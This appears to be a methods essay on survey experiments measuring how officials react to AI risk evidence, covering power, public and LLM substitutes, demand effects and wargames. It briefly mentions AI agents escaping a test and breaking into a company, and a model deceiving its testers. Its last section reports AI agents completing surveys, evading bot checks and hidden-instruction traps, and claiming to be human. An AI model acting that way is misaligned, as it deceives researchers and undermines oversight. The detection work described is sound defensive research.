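The correlation measures how alike one person's answers are. Some legislators are much more willing than others to call a hearing, regardless of the report. When each person reads only one kind of report, these differences make the comparison between groups less precise. When each person reads both kinds, the researcher can compare answers from the same legislator, so the differences cancel out. Giving each person both kinds therefore matters as much as giving each person more reports.

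| How 100 officials judge the reports | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| One report each | 28 points |
| Six reports each, all from the same source | 18 points |
| Six reports each, three from each source | 10 points |

Having each participant judge several reports is even more useful in studies of AI company leaders. If 40 of them took part, the smallest detectable effect would fall from 44 points with one report each to 15 points with six.

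These figures rest on several assumptions besides evenly split answers:

- The source has the same effect on everyone. If its effect varied between officials with a standard deviation of 20 points, the detectable effect would rise from just under 10 points to 11.
- Answers correlate at 0.3. This is a guess, and a pilot should check it. The detectable effect would be 11 points with no correlation and 7 with a correlation of 0.6.
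- Everyone judges all six reports.
- Judging one report doesn't change how officials judge the next, which researchers call having no carry-over.

The last assumption is the most likely to fail. Seeing a 20% risk alongside a 5% one could exaggerate the effect of the stated probability. Or an official may notice that only the source changes and give the same answer every time to look consistent, which would hide the source's effect. Using only each person's first answer would raise the smallest detectable effect back to 28 points.

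With only 100 officials, a moderate amount of carry-over between reports would go unnoticed, because the effect estimated from the first report alone has a standard error of 10 points. It is better to check for carry-over with 1,000 members of the public, which reduces the standard error to about 3 points. The public may be distracted by different things than officials are, but a design that confuses the public will probably confuse officials too.

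### Blocking, and testing many features

Blocking means sorting officials into similar groups, such as by party, and randomising within each group. Suppose an experiment has 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and without any treatment 70% of the Democrats and 30% of the Republicans would call a hearing. If the researcher ignores party and splits the 100 in half at random, there is about a 7% chance that one half will contain 30 or more of the Democrats. With a 30–20 split, the share who would call a hearing would differ by 8 points between the halves even if the treatment did nothing. Blocking by party prevents this imbalance.

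In this example, accounting for the blocks in the analysis lowers the detectable effect only from 28 points to 26. Adjusting for answers to a pre-treatment question that predicts the outcome well helps more. If officials' earlier answers about AI regulation correlate at 0.7 with their later answers about a hearing, this adjustment lowers the detectable effect to 20 points.

Small studies also tempt researchers to look for something that worked. The hospital report has eight features, two of them with three levels, which makes ten comparisons. If none of the features had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 40%. If the researcher also asks about two decisions, it could be as high as 64%. The researcher should therefore say in the preregistration which one or two features are the main test, which decision is the main outcome, how many officials the study needs,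 and what the researcher will do if only 60 reply. The report can still include the other features, but as ideas to test in later studies.

A researcher who wants to test all ten comparisons has to use a stricter standard. One option is to require each p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the feature had no effect) to be below 0.5% instead of 5%. Keeping 80% power would then take about 70% more officials. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. The researcher sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, the next with 1.5% and so on up to 5%, and finds the last one that is under its limit. That result and all those before it count as findings. If the five smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.8%, 1.2%, 3.4% and 4.6%, and the rest are above 10%, all five would pass the ordinary test but only the first three would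 pass this one. The procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among the findings at or below 5%.

### What 162 paired experiments showed

Officials are scarce, so a large public sample is an obvious substitute. A study in which a thousand people judge six reports each can detect effects as small as about 3 points, but the public may not respond as officials do.

The largest test of whether ordinary people can substitute for officials is a 2022 article by Joshua Kertzer. He collected 26 studies that had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The size of the effect differed significantly between the two groups for 39 of the 162 treatments, and for only 19 (12%) after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons.

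Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, reanalysed the collection following a preregistered plan. They dropped 23 treatments that were placebos, non-political or manipulation checks, and pooled similar treatments within the same study, which left 90. The share with significant differences rose to 23% after correction. They think Kertzer's result holds, since most treatments still showed no significant difference.

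But most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either group. Only 28 significantly changed the public's answers, and 30 changed the elites'. Guntermann and Lenz report these counts out of 139 treatments in their text, but their figure shows that the counts come from the 90 pooled treatments, so about a third worked in each group.

A treatment that nobody notices will affect officials and the public equally. If a vignette mentions in its ninth line that a second team confirmed the evidence, and neither legislators nor voters take it in, both effects are zero and the public seems to be a perfect stand-in for officials. Only 13 of the treatments in this collection came with a manipulation check to test whether participants had noticed them.

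Elites and the public differed more often when a treatment had a significant effect on at least one of the two groups. The effects differed in 19 of 30 cases (63%) where the effect on elites was significant, in 43% of cases where the effect on the public was significant, and in 7% of cases where neither was significant.

The 63% is probably too high. Most elite samples are small, and in a small sample the effects that reach significance tend to be exaggerated, as explained above. An exaggerated effect on officials will look different from the effect on the public even if the true effects are the same. The 63% also comes from only thirty cases. So the true rate of disagreement among treatments that have an effect may well lie between Kertzer's 12% and this 63%. That range is too wide to justify assuming that officials and voters respond alike.

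Low power can also hide real differences between officials and the public. If 100 officials and 1,000 members of the public each read one report, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 29 points or more between the effects on the two groups. Suppose confirmation by a second team raised support for a hearing by 20 points among officials and 10 among the public. A study of this size would miss that gap about five times out of six. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average power of political science studies is 11%. Even if the estimated gap were zero, a margin of error of 21 points would mean the study had not shown that the groups respond similarly. Researchers who want to show that the public is a good substitute should say beforehand how large a gap would matter to them, then check whether their confidence interval rules it out.

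Guntermann and Lenz found closer agreement between the two groups' opinions without any treatment. Across the studies, average answers in the elite and public control groups correlated at 0.87. So a public sample is fairly good for predicting which proposals officials will prefer, though it can miss important exceptions. In one study in the collection, ordinary people thought voters would reject candidates who supported political violence, while politicians if anything thought that violence might help.

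### Officials may respond more strongly

In conjoint experiments on subjects close to their work, officials have tended to respond in the same direction as the public but more strongly. For *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, Scholten and Zhirkov (2025) recruited 147 US State Department employees through LinkedIn adverts and 985 members of the public through an online panel. Each participant saw six pairs of invented countries and said which country in each pair it would be more justified to attack. The countries varied in six features, including political system, alliance with the United States and trade.

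Both the public and the State Department staff were less willing to justify attacking a democracy or an ally, but almost all the effects were considerably larger among the staff. More trade with the United States made only the staff less willing to justify an attack, so surveying only the public would have missed this effect.

Education and attitudes seem to explain part of the gap. All the staff had been to college, compared with 46% of the public, and they scored lower on ethnocentrism (a preference for one's own group over others). Within the public sample, college graduates and people low in ethnocentrism were also more reluctant to attack democracies. Kertzer similarly found that the views of leaders and the public in foreign policy surveys correlated much more closely once he adjusted for demographics. A sample of graduates who follow politics is therefore probably a better substitute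 than a cross-section of the population.

In *Elitism versus Populism*, Bram (2025) compared politicians and voters on whether they would bend the rules of democracy for their own party. In his first three experiments, participants read about proposals that would weaken a minority party, such as letting the governor appoint the committee that draws voting districts. A random half of the scenarios described the participant's own party as being in control, and the rest didn't name a party. Bram scored support from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

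Knowing that their own party would benefit raised support by 17 points among local officials, 12 among state legislators and 11 among the public. This similarity would have been hard to guess from a plain survey, because local officials gave more democratic answers than the public when Bram asked both groups abstract questions about minority rights, such as whether a majority should be able to ban certain opinions.

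He then ran a conjoint experiment in which participants chose between imagined outcomes of the 2024 elections. The results were less alike.

| Feature of the outcome | Effect on local officials' choices | Effect on the public's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Own party wins the presidency and Congress | +57 points | +34 points |
| State bans all opposing candidates | −20 points | −8 points |

Officials cared more than the public about winning and about the ban. As Bram emphasises, both groups put victory ahead of fair competition. But a researcher who used the public's answers to predict how much a ban would put officials off would have underestimated the effect by a factor of two and a half.

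Some of these gaps may come from inattention. A person who clicks at random shows no preference, so if 40% of a public sample did so, a true effect of 57 points would shrink to 34, which is the gap Bram found on winning. But 40% would be a lot, and random clicking can't explain why the public in Scholten and Zhirkov's experiment was readier than usual to justify an attack on a country with a strong military, an effect the paper doesn't report for the staff. Low response rates may also contribute. Only 3.7% of the local officials invited to Bram's first survey completed it, and they may have stronger opinions than their colleagues.

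Officials and the public can also respond in opposite ways. Danish councillors read evidence in a more partisan way when they had to justify their readings, while the public seemed to become less partisan. Pereira and Öhberg offer one reason in *The Expertise Paradox*, based on two experiments with Swedish politicians. Politicians who know a subject well are more confident in their own positions, and this may lead them to discount opinions they disagree with. A legislator who has chaired a technology committee for six years might dismiss an AI report that would alarm a voter, or might take it more seriously because they know what the test involved. An experiment on the public can't show which of these the legislator would do.

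Ordinary people are even less useful as substitutes when the question is about officials' role. Kertzer and colleagues had to ask foreign policy leaders themselves to show that these leaders misjudge what Americans want. Studying a regulator's decision to order a 90-day delay likewise requires asking regulators, since no member of the public has had to defend such an order in court.

### Language models as simulated officials

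Researchers can have a language model answer as, say, a 58-year-old Republican state senator as many times as they like, for a fraction of a cent per answer. Political scientists have been testing how far such answers can be trusted, and there is some support for using them. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) cites a study which found that GPT-4 could predict the effects of treatments in 70 nationally representative American survey experiments.

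*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) is the closest test with real politicians. Four language models played 710 members of the parliament in 47 votes held in 2024. For each vote, a model received a member's name, age, country, party and similar details, along with anonymised speeches from the debate. Accuracy was scored from 0 to 1, with more weight on the more common kinds of vote. The best model scored 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always guessing the majority vote. That model almost never predicted an abstention, and it did worst on parties at the left and right edges of the parliament.

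This result is respectable for predicting votes, but an experiment measures how evidence changes a vote. The strongest predictor in the simulations was a member's national party. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches with versions arguing the opposite, the score of the same model, answering without written reasoning, fell only from 0.772 to 0.753, though simulated members of the far-left and far-right groups voted against proposals much more often. Nobody knows how the real members would have voted after hearing the opposite speeches, so we can't tell whether the simulated ones responded too much or too little. A model can predict most votes correctly from party positions and still be wrong about whether a test result would change anyone's vote.

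Hung and colleagues used five language models to repeat six published conjoint studies of the public, on subjects such as immigration and climate agreements. Each simulated participant had the demographic details of a real one and saw the same options. The models usually got the direction of the effects right but were much worse at estimating their size. Their typical error often exceeded 5 points, which is as large as the median effect in such experiments. They were even worse at predicting differences between subgroups, and none matched the choices of individual people well.

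The models did consistently match how often each feature appeared among the options people chose. This is easy to do, because the researchers' random draw largely determines how often each feature appears.

Different models also gave different results for the same study, and the differences were often larger than the ordinary margin of error. A researcher who tried five models could pick the one whose answers suited the hypothesis. Hung and colleagues point out that their tests may overstate how well the models perform, since the original results were published and may have been in the training data. But they left out models that reason at length before answering, and the models they used date from 2024 and 2025. Much stronger models now exist and may do better.

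Simulated answers also vary less than real ones, a problem that *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) calls variance collapse. National security practitioners' estimates of the chance of losing control of AI had a standard deviation of about 32 points. If simulated practitioners' estimates had a standard deviation of 16, a researcher who used them to plan a study of real practitioners would recruit a quarter of the people needed. Wang tested two models on a survey covering 30 European countries and found that they predicted individuals' attitudes very poorly. Even for national averages, the average of neighbouring countries' real survey results was a better guide than the models.

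The other weakness is false precision. A researcher can simulate 10,000 state legislators, more than exist, and get a tiny margin of error. That margin measures how consistent the model's answers are, not how close they are to those of real legislators.

The case for using models is better when they reconstruct opinions that people wrote about widely at the time. Wu (2025) argues for doing this when an event has coloured experts' memories. After the Department of Government Efficiency's mass layoffs in 2025, Wu had language models compare federal agencies in pairs to score their ideology. The scores matched expert ratings from before the layoffs and predicted which agencies the department targeted. Researchers might try to reconstruct how officials saw the leading AI companies before the July 2026 break-ins in the same way. They would need a model whose training data ended before that July,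 because text about the break-ins could affect its answers.

### When to use each substitute

Researchers can use a language model to test a survey before people take it. The model can flag ambiguous wording, such as "a hospital group", and researchers can use its answers to check that the survey software records everything and the analysis code runs. Its estimates shouldn't decide the sample size or appear in the results as if they came from officials. But researchers can ask several models to predict the results, register the predictions, and compare them with what officials later do. Hung and colleagues suggest running a test of this kind before the human results are public, so that the models can't have memorised them. After a few such tests, researchers would know how far to trust models on this subject.

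A large public sample is good enough when the theory is about people in general. The "lives saved" wording that has misled ordinary people for decades also misled staff at the World Bank and Britain's aid department, so a study of how wording affects reactions to AI risk could reasonably start with the public and may not need officials at all. A public sample is also well suited to testing for carry-over, estimating how strongly answers correlate, and finding out which background facts people are guessing about.

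Removing features from the hospital report can also help. If 1,000 graduates judge six reports each, a two-level feature that makes a difference of less than 3 points is a candidate for removal. The researcher should still keep any feature that officials have a particular reason to notice, as the State Department staff did with trade. Rivals' release dates, for example, might matter little to the public but a great deal to a regulator or a company leader.

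Researchers need to recruit officials to learn the size of an effect on officials, what their legal powers are, or what they think voters and colleagues believe. Since few will take part, it makes sense to start from the public result and update it with the officials' data using Bayes' rule. Suppose confirmation by a second team raises support for a hearing by 12 points among the public, and the researcher thinks the effect on officials is probably similar, with a standard deviation of 10 points. An experiment with 100 officials, one report each, then finds an effect of 24 points with a standard error of 10. The two sources get equal weight because they are equally uncertain, so the best estimate for officials is 18 points, with a standard error of about 7.

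The estimate depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 10 points. With 3 points instead, the estimate would have been 13, and the officials' answers would hardly have affected it. The researcher should therefore settle this figure in the preregistration, ideally from past experiments that tested both groups and had treatments that worked.

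## Why answers in a survey may differ from real decisions

Even a precise estimate from enough officials describes only what they say in a survey. An experiment might find that legislators are 18 percentage points more likely to say they would call a hearing when a second team agrees with a finding, but that doesn't show whether they would actually call one. Survey answers can differ from real decisions for several reasons, which need different remedies.

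### Nothing is at stake

A legislator who says in a survey that she would call a hearing faces none of the consequences of calling one. A real hearing uses up committee time, may annoy a company that employs her constituents, and makes her look foolish if the danger turns out to be small. Researchers can seldom measure how much this affects survey answers, because they rarely find a real decision that closely matches a hypothetical one.

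Until 2003 some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, country of origin and a few other features, then voted in secret. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compares these votes with a 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. Participants judged invented applicants described by the same seven features. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five designs, which presented applicants singly or in pairs and as a paragraph or a table. They also tried one design on students and university staff.

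| Design | Average error in a feature's effect | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a table, accept or reject each | 2 points | 9 points |
| Pairs in paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 points | 15 points |
| Pairs in a table, must choose one | 4 points | 21 points |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points |
| One applicant in a table | 5 points | 19 points |
| Students and staff: pairs in a table, must choose one | 7 points | 28 points |

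In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. No other feature mattered nearly as much. Participants who judged pairs in a table and could accept or reject each applicant showed almost exactly the same penalty. Those who read one paragraph at a time, the format closest to the real leaflets, showed no significant penalty. This failure is hard to see from an average error of 4 points, because most features barely affected the real votes. By a rough calculation, a survey that found no effect for any feature would also have been off by only 3 or 4 points on average.

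Attention probably explains much of the difference. Of the people who read single paragraphs, 72% accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% of those who judged pairs in a table. People who saw pairs spent about 60% longer on the task but were no more likely to complain about its length. For the hospital report, these results favour showing officials two reports side by side and asking for a separate decision on each.

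Even the best design implied that voters would reject only about 21% of the actual applicants, when they rejected 37%. So if 40% of legislators say they would call a hearing after a government report and 30% say they would after a company report, the 10-point gap is more reliable than either percentage.

The Swiss result may not carry over fully to legislators. The voters decided in private, and the leaflet contained nearly everything most of them knew about an applicant. A legislator votes in public after hearing from lobbyists, party leaders and constituents, none of whom appear in a vignette. Hainmueller and colleagues warn that such experiments may match real decisions less closely in other settings.

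A survey also guarantees that participants see the evidence. Hall's draft paper on foreign policy experiments, *Bringing the Public Back In*, describes a study in which political adverts stopped having an effect once viewers had a remote control and could change the channel. Legislators can also ignore evidence, as the unopened polling dashboards showed. Researchers could give officials a similar choice by listing the titles of six briefings, including one on AI, and letting each official open two. They could randomly vary whether the AI briefing's title mentions a hospital attack. Comparing everyone who saw each version of the list, including those who didn't open the AI briefing, would show how much of an effect remains when officials can ignore the evidence.

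When a field experiment is impossible, researchers can attach a small consequence to an answer. Vivalt and Coville promised to carry out one participant's choice between programmes. A legislature's research office could promise to request the test records of whichever AI company most participants pick.

### Pleasing the researcher

Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. This is called a demand effect. For example, an official who sees a vignette stress that a second team agreed with a finding might infer that the agreement is supposed to matter, and say that it does.

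*Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) tested whether people change their answers to match what they think researchers want. It repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people online, including one on whether Americans are less willing to attack a democracy, and told some participants the hypothesis. In some versions, one random group read that the researchers expected a positive effect and another read that they expected a negative one. People who read an explicit hypothesis were 10 to 22 percentage points more likely to identify it later, but they didn't shift their answers to confirm it. A 25-cent bonus for answering as the researchers hoped made no detectable difference on average, though it did in some of the experiments.

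To estimate the most that participants might change their answers to please researchers, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately hinted at the answer they wanted in 11 standard tasks. Their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they consider modest. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, however, that is 6 or 7 percentage points, and the median effect in highly cited conjoint experiments is only 5. The usual error is probably smaller, because an ordinary vignette doesn't push participants towards an answer as these hints did. In a 2026 review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

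A researcher studying AI evidence could use Mummolo and Peterson's method in the public pilot, giving two groups of participants opposite hypotheses to read. If both groups respond to the hospital report in the same way, a wish to please the researcher is unlikely to explain the result.

### Making a point

Unlike online participants, a senator who has campaigned for strict AI rules has a stake in what a study concludes, and so does an executive whose company opposes such rules. Either may use their survey answers to argue for their side.

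A senator who would call for a hearing whatever the report says adds nothing to the measured effect. Motives distort the result more when they depend on which version a person reads. Suppose an executive finds a government institute's report convincing but doesn't want the institute to gain more power. He might rate that report as weak and the same report from a university as strong. The researcher would then report that executives distrust government testing, when this one only opposes giving the institute more power.

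Some participants may also mislead because an honest answer could embarrass them. Indirect questioning helps because no single answer reveals what a person thinks. In a list experiment, for example, participants report only how many statements are true. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of researchers, describes an alternative called the endorsement experiment, in which everyone rates a policy but a random half first read that a controversial group supports it. If legislators like compulsory testing less when a named AI company backs it, they have revealed something about their view of the company without being asked about it.

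The other alternative is randomised response. Each participant privately rolls a die before answering a sensitive question, such as "Has your company released a model despite unresolved objections from safety staff?" Anyone who rolls a 1 must say yes, anyone who rolls a 6 must say no, and the rest tell the truth. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about the person who gave it. If $\pi$ is the true share of yeses, the expected share is

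$$\lambda=\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{2}{3}\,\pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\tfrac{3}{2}\left(\lambda-\tfrac{1}{6}\right)$$

If 40% of 100 managers say yes, the estimate is that 35% would say yes if everyone told the truth. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 9 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

Indirect questions can recover answers that people hide. When researchers compared survey answers with the official count from Mississippi's 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure, direct questions had considerably understated the vote against it, while indirect ones came much closer. But people often hide less than researchers fear. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) examined 30 years of list experiments and found that the bias was often below 10 percentage points, according to a summary by PoliSciData,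 a website for teachers of political analysis. In a survey of only a few dozen lab leaders, a list experiment would usually add more error through imprecision than it removes by reducing bias.

For small groups, a private direct question is a better choice than a list experiment. *Unbiased and Accurate* (2025) introduces a "ballot-bag" survey and tests it in a field experiment in Egypt on irregular migration. The survey's estimates closely matched those of a list experiment and varied much less, so it detected effects that the list experiment missed. At a closed meeting of AI managers, a researcher could hand out paper forms that differ only in the version of the vignette printed on them, then collect them in a sealed box. Each form would show which version the person read but not who filled it in.

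None of these methods stops someone from answering in a way meant to influence the published result. An executive who knows his answer is untraceable can still claim that no evidence would make him delay a model, and that answer will affect the average. Researchers can look for this by recording each person's public position in advance and checking whether the effect comes mainly from people who had not taken one. They can also ask executives what leaders of rival companies would do. This gives them less reason to defend their own company, but it may encourage them to disparage rivals.

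### Decisions made in groups

Officials answer a survey individually, but a committee, an agency or a company board usually makes the real decision. Some critics of psychological research on foreign policy argue that individual errors may cancel out or grow in a group. Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested this in experiments published in 2022. They studied biases linked to hawkish choices, such as taking risks to avoid a loss and disliking a proposal because the other side made it.

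The groups were just as biased as individuals. Groups with a leader did not differ significantly from groups whose members decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

This is reassuring for researchers who test officials alone, at least for errors that most people share. It also fits the results from the British aid economists, who read tables better in pairs but were still swayed by the "lives saved" wording. A committee may therefore correct a member who misreads "four out of 77" but still react to an alarming description as its members would individually.

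Real decisions may also differ from survey answers because some advisers' opinions count more than others'. According to a Center for Political Studies (2022) talk notice, Kertzer and colleagues compiled 2,881 discussions between US presidents and their foreign policy advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish each of 1,073 decision-makers was and found that advisers' leanings shaped what governments did. Presidents choose their advisers, so part of this could reflect presidents who already wanted a tougher policy appointing people who agreed. In an experiment on AI, researchers could randomly assign groups of officials to hear from either a safety researcher or an economist before discussing the same test result.

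Experimenters could also vary how much time participants have. One group might get ten minutes to decide on a release and another a whole day. Short and long deadlines are both realistic, since a legislature may consider a bill for months, while Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began reviewing old tests.

Wargames combine these pressures. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends them for studying rare events and decisions that leave little evidence. Players take roles in a scenario, follow rules and face the consequences of their choices. The scenario need not involve a war. In an AI version, one team could run a company, another a regulator and a third a rival developer. The players would receive a worrying test result in the first round. In the second, the rival might release its model, and the players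 would have to respond to each other as well as to the evidence.

In *Article Review 157*, a review of an article by Lin-Greenberg and colleagues, Tecott (2022) describes four advantages they see in games over surveys. Players are more absorbed, are closer to real decision-makers, interact with each other, and face the consequences of their decisions. Tecott accepts that this may make games more realistic than surveys but doubts that they are always realistic enough, because nobody playing a game feels the stress of a decision that could kill millions.

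Games are also expensive, and researchers usually have less control over what differs between groups when a game is more absorbing. The staff who decide the outcome of each move have a lot of influence. Tecott notes that they often work quickly, explain little and have teaching goals of their own, so they may steer the game. An article in Lawfare adds that one game represents only one possible future, and that organisers who run a series often change the game along the way, so the games can't be compared.

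Studying group decisions also takes more participants, because 100 officials playing in teams of five produce only 20 decisions. With 10 teams per version, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is about 63 percentage points, compared with 28 if the same officials answered one question each. Researchers can recover some of the lost statistical power by asking every player for a private judgement after reading the evidence and before any discussion. They should also write the rules for each outcome in advance and have them applied by staff who don't know which version a team has read.

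Lin-Greenberg and colleagues think games are better at explaining decisions than at predicting them. Tecott thinks this undersells games, because a well-designed one, repeated often enough, can test causes just as other experiments do. Few studies of AI officials will be able to repeat a game that often. Three or four games could still reveal considerations that a vignette has left out, such as a company lawyer's fear of admitting liability, and researchers could then add these to a survey experiment.

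### Evidence that officials have already seen

If a break-in changed an official's mind about AI agents in July 2026, she won't change it again when a researcher shows her the same break-in in December. She will look indifferent to evidence that has already persuaded her.

Suppose a share $e$ of participants have already seen the evidence and fully taken it in, and that it moves everyone else by $\delta$ points. The experiment then measures

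$$(1-e)\times\delta$$

If 70% of officials already know about the break-ins described in an incident report, and reading it raises the other officials' estimate of the danger by 20 points, the average measured effect is 6 points, because the report changes only the newcomers' estimates. A researcher might conclude that incident reports hardly matter to officials, even though this one had mattered a great deal.

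Familiar subjects seem to produce smaller effects. Hall describes McDonald's 2020 replication of an experiment on whether the public punishes a president who threatens another country and then backs down. The penalty was 14 points smaller when the president was Barack Obama than when he was an invented Democrat. Hall's explanation is that people who know more about a subject are harder to persuade. Officials have no prior knowledge of an invented company, so the hospital report may overstate how strongly they would react to a real company's next report.

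Measuring officials' estimates of the danger before they read a report helps explain why the report had little effect. If their estimates already matched what the evidence implies, a small effect suggests that they had absorbed the news. If their estimates start low and stay low, they have probably dismissed the report. Comparing officials who have heard of an incident with those who haven't won't separate these explanations, because people who follow AI news differ in other ways.

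Researchers can also vary how new the evidence is. A random half of officials could read about the attack on Hugging Face, and the other half about the two unsanctioned actions that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August, which may be less familiar. Because the incidents also differ in seriousness, members of the public who know of neither should first rate how serious each one is. An unpublished result would be best. An evaluation group could show one to officials under embargo a few days before publication, provided that the delay doesn't keep a danger from people who need to act on it.

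### Scenarios that go out of date

In 2025, a vignette about AI agents that escape from a test and break into another company would have had no real precedent. After July 2026, the same text reads like a news report. Results from the two years wouldn't be comparable, because participants in 2025 would have been judging whether such a thing could happen, while those in late 2026 would have been judging what to do about it.

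Wars and trade disputes change more slowly than AI, so researchers in those fields can often reuse a scenario for a decade. The Swiss survey took place more than ten years after the referendums, and its results still matched them. Researchers on AI should expect a scenario to stay current for only months, which is another reason to recruit in short waves. Each wave would include one vignette that stays the same throughout and one based on current events. Changes in the control group's answers to the fixed vignette would show how far opinion had drifted.

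Researchers could also run experiments around real model releases. Suppose they have a panel of 100 officials. On the day a leading company publishes test results for a new model, they send a two-page summary of the results to a random half of the panel, and to the other half ten days later. Everyone answers the same questions on the fifth day. Both halves will have seen the news, so the difference between their answers measures what a clear summary adds to it, which would be useful for a government testing institute to know.

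The researchers can't predict the date or the results, but they can register a rule beforehand, such as using the next five releases by any of four named companies. The rule prevents them from picking the releases that suit them. They also need ethical approval and a template for the summary in place before the first release.

A study of one release could reliably detect only effects of about 28 points or more. Pooling five releases lowers this threshold to about 13 points if the researchers draw new groups each time. The pooled figure assumes that a summary has roughly the same effect each time, which is doubtful if one release is routine and the next involves a model that tried to deceive its testers. An official who receives five summaries may also start following AI more closely than her colleagues do.

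### AI agents as participants

AI agents may now answer the surveys that researchers email to people. In 2025, building an agent that could complete surveys by itself and evade the usual checks took engineering work. By early 2026, anyone could assemble one from free software. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 3,242 Americans to a survey about attitudes to AI with those of nine such agents, which each completed it 40 times. Three of the agents ran on a single powerful desktop computer at no cost beyond electricity. The others cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey.

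Each of the nine agents failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Seven agents ticked a box that only software could see in at least half of their attempts, while one commercial agent ticked it in only 3%. One hidden instruction in the page caught the five agents built on free browser software on every attempt, but never caught the four fully commercial ones. A widely used service for detecting automated traffic detected none of the agents. Written answers were the clearest sign of an agent, since all nine differed from people far more in their wording than in their timing or ratings.

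These results may understate the problem because the researchers used models that are now old and didn't train them to avoid detection. But they report that agents still seem rare on most platforms that pay people to answer surveys.

Those estimates are a poor guide to officials, whose offices have a different motive. Aides already answer factual surveys on a legislator's behalf, and one might paste a survey into a chatbot to clear the inbox. An assistant program that handles the office's email might also complete the survey without anybody noticing. Even if a person answers, the program may have first shortened the vignette to two lines and left out the detail that the researcher varied.

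A few artificial answers can distort a small study. Suppose the government institute's name raises support for a hearing by 5 points among real officials and by 25 points among AI agents, and that agents supply 15% of the answers. The measured effect is

$$0.85\times5+0.15\times25=8\text{ points}$$

Attention checks can make this worse. If every agent remembers who produced the evidence but only 60% of officials do, dropping everyone who fails the check raises the agents' share of the sample to 23% and the measured effect to 9.5 points.

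Analysing written answers to detect AI use is also less useful with officials than it was with the public, because researchers have no large sample of legislators' own writing for comparison and a press secretary's polished paragraph may resemble a chatbot's. Asking participants whether they used AI is worth doing, but only one of the nine AI agents regularly admitted it, and the researchers had told them all to identify as human.

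The most reliable way to know who is answering is to supervise the survey, either by watching officials complete it at a training course or by reading the vignette aloud in a video interview. If a study has to use email, the researcher can give each office its own link, let participants report help from an aide or an AI tool, and phone a random fifth of them to ask why they answered as they did. An official who read the hospital report should be able to say something about it. The share who can't indicates how much of the sample to distrust, but with 100 participants the estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 calls.
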